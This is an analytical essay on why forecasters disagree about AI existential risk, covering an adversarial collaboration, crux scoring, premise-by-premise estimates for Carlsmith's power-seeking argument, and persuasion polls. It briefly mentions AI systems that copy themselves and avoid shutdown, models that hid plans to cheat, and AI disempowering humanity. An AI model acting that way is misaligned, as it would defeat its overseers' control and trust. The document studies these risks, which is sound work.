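The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more contact between them. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and, ideally, what would settle the matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

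For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
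| Year by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics hardly moved in percentage points, but in odds, which suit small probabilities better, they moved about as much as the concerned group. The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

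Only part of that modest convergence came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

"Existential catastrophe" meant only extinction, or a collapse that held the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. One commenter thought this covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expected, since an AI that took over the world might leave many people alive. But the two groups also disagreed greatly on a less extreme question. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

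Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. There was at least one lapse, which another commenter noticed. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares made the same point against Carlsmith, so the omission may have mattered.

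### How to score a crux

The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated how likely the event was, how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened, and how likely they would consider one if it didn't. These three answers have to combine into the person's current estimate of the chance of catastrophe, just as the branches of the 2026 doom map combine into a total.

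Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good crux for a concerned person whose risk estimate starts at 25%. The crux is an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The expected estimate is still 25%, as it must be, but the person expects to move by 7.5 points on average.

The size of that expected movement depends on where someone starts, so the institute compared each question with an oracle who simply reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. One common way to do this uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone knows the answer:

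−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

By my name for it, an ideal crux would remove all of this uncertainty.

 

In the example, learning whether the event happened would remove about 5% of it on average. Half or more of the people in each group found a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle.

A crux can also be scored by how much it should narrow the gap between two people. The highest-scoring crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, it would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5%.

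Large reductions in the expected gap between two people's estimates are hard to get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person puts the risk at 25% and the other at 1%, and both think an event has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, they move to 35% and 2%, and if it doesn't, they move to 15% and 0%. The gap becomes either 33 or 15 points, which averages 24, the same as before. Unless the result could leave the person with the lower estimate holding the higher one, a question narrows the expected gap only if the two disagree about how likely the event is. The two sides in this debate often expect similar things of the next few years, so questions they disagree on are scarce.

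The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which take up a lot of public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups. Whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030 was a strong crux for both. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence.

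### What has happened to the cruxes

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and some will be awkward to judge. A commenter on Rosenberg and colleagues' post pointed out that, for a model running on specialised hardware, one criterion for the METR question would be far harder to meet than the others. Another question is whether a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030; its wording is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data files.

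The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. Some have occurred since 2023, including models that learned to hide their plans to cheat and the 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents. Neither is the finding that the METR question is about, and it is unclear whether either has changed the estimates of any of the 22 participants. The institute could ask the participants now instead of waiting for 2030. If a clear demonstration came and the sceptics stayed at 0.12%, that would suggest they had misjudged what would persuade them.

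### What Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about

Carlsmith's reviewers, who included philosophers and AI researchers, gave their own probabilities for his six premises. So did a group of superforecasters, whose median estimates appear in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table leaves out Soares and an anonymous reviewer whose answers were ambiguous. The overall probabilities are not always the product of the premise probabilities.

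| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment hard | Major damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
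| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

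Breaking down the estimates revealed disagreements that can't be seen in the totals. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both ended at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that the systems would arrive by 2070 but thought that misaligned ones would almost certainly do great damage. The anonymous reviewer expected the systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but thought that early warnings would let people prevent the damage. A new result about timelines should therefore matter a lot for Wallace's estimate but hardly at all for the anonymous reviewer's.

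The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected powerful systems that are hard to align, but thought people would keep control of them. The last premise, that losing control would be a catastrophe, is partly a question of ethics, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

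The breakdown did not capture all of some reviewers' disagreement. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Lifland objected in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the premises focus attention on avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. He thought this could lead readers to underestimate the risk.

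These figures don't show whether working through the premises changed anyone's overall view, because the reviewers gave no estimate beforehand. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate a little, reasoning that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised it, so lower ones ought to reduce it. He didn't lower it further because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on long-term questions is short.

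### Polls on ten arguments

Most readers of an argument about AI risk are not forecasters, and they spend minutes on it. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* let readers vote on whether each argument was compelling. One reader of the LessWrong version wanted to vote on how much each argument changed the odds. That would have been more informative, because someone can find an argument compelling without learning anything new from it.

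*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports four small polls of the American public, with about 570 participants in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, rated it, and then gave a second estimate. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. If those percentages represent 100 people who went up and 75 who went down, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 17. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

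In the first poll, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their risk estimates and only 7 raised them. The team thinks the counterarguments were the reason, since estimates rose overall in two later polls without them. That may be right, though participants were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments. If the team is right, whether readers' estimates rise or fall depends heavily on what the editor includes.

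One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, under a heading that presented this as a reason to fear AI. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising their risk estimates. Perhaps, as one commenter suggested, they meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, we can't learn much about the other ten arguments from the ratings. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates, possibly because it included the experts' estimate of around 5%, which gave participants who had started higher a reason to lower theirs.

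The format of the question also affects the answers. People gave lower estimates when they chose from ranges such as "1–5%" than when they typed a number or used a slider. In a survey that accompanied the persuasion tournament, members of the public gave figures about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Because format can change answers this much, a shift of 1.3 points is hard to interpret.

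### An hour at Harvard

A live event changed people's views more. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them.

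| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert row is based on only two people. The rest of the pattern makes sense, because someone who already knows an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. This may partly explain why the tournament's participants hardly changed their views. The pattern doesn't show that the newcomers became more accurate. They had spent an hour with Soares, a practised advocate, and may have felt some pressure to agree with him even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, and there was no comparison group.

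### Forecasts that have come due

People who hold a view through months of argument might have good reasons for it or might just be stubborn. The long-term estimates can't show which, but some short-term forecasts by the same kinds of people can now be checked.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts less so, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published a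 computer-checked AI solution to one in September 2026.

The tournament's results on AI are consistent with this. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored 38 questions that had resolved. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then.

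Other forecasts were about right or predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results, with one large underestimate on a cybersecurity test. Two of Carlsmith's most worried reviewers helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later put it at about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

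The sceptics, whose estimates of catastrophe stayed stable, made some poor forecasts of what AI would be able to do. That is a reason for them to be less confident, but it supports the other side less than one might expect. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Correcting the error would also change the superforecasters' answer to Carlsmith very little. They gave the systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, and raising that to 100%, with everything else the same, takes their overall figure from 1% to 1.25%. Most of their optimism comes from the 5% for disempowerment, and results on a mathematics benchmark provide little evidence about that, except that faster progress leaves people less time to prepare.

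### Why so few people moved

The arguments for concern about AI may be weak. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued that if smart people with good forecasting records and little at stake spend many hours on a complicated argument and are not persuaded, its supporters should worry. Others replied that the institute had picked these sceptics for their scepticism, and that their records came from geopolitical questions that resolve within months. The first reply is a good one, although superforecasters in the earlier tournament, who weren't selected for their views on AI, didn't change their views much either. But the sceptics' case also failed to persuade the concerned group, so if failing to persuade opponents shows that an argument is weak, both sides have weak arguments.

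The two groups may have started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so a prediction of sudden extinction would need extraordinary evidence. The concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. On that view, the burden of proof falls on whoever expects humanity to be an exception.

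People who agree about every argument can still disagree about the conclusion because they started with different odds. Under Bayes' theorem, a person responds to a new argument by multiplying their odds by a number that reflects how strongly it favours one side. If two people agree on that number, the ratio between their odds, such as 208, stays the same. They draw closer only if the evidence becomes overwhelming or they interpret it differently.

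It can also be reasonable to resist an argument without finding the flaw in it. One commenter with a background in philosophy had seen many arguments in that field with plausible premises that convinced only their supporters. If a sceptic thinks that a sound argument of this length would seem convincing 90% of the time, and an unsound one 60% of the time, being convinced should multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising an estimate of 0.10% to 0.15%. The sceptics actually moved to 0.12%, which is close to that. However, a person can discount convincing arguments in this way only when they dislike the conclusion. Someone who distrusts long arguments for doom should be as wary of long arguments that everything will be fine.

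Different starting points seem to me the best-supported of these explanations.

 

The two groups understood each other and agreed that very capable AI was likely this century, but their estimates of when it would displace humans still differed by four centuries. *Why They Disagree* found something similar in podcast interviews, where disagreements about existential risk mostly stemmed from causal claims and forecasts. But caution about long arguments is hard to separate from a sceptical starting point, and a few sceptics were not complacent about the risk, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

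Small changes in belief are also common elsewhere. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could test their dispute with an experiment, but the participants in the AI project could not.

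### The missing control group

None of these studies can isolate the effect of structure. The adversarial collaboration had no group that discussed AI risk without looking for cruxes, which would have shown whether eight weeks of ordinary conversation changes estimates as much as eight weeks of scoring questions. It also had no group that only gave estimates in April and again in May, which would have measured the effect of the news after GPT-4. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates mentioned that news. Cullen and Sharma's border-wall pilot did at least compare an argument map with prose.

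A better study would randomly assign sceptics and concerned people to three groups: one that only gives estimates twice, one that reads and talks freely, and one that spends the same hours with the same material on premises and cruxes. It would need many more than 11 people per group, because with groups of that size, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of belief. Researchers should also ask every participant to name the opponent's most important premise and predict the opponent's answer to it. The structured group might do better at that even if nobody's estimate of the chance of catastrophe changed.
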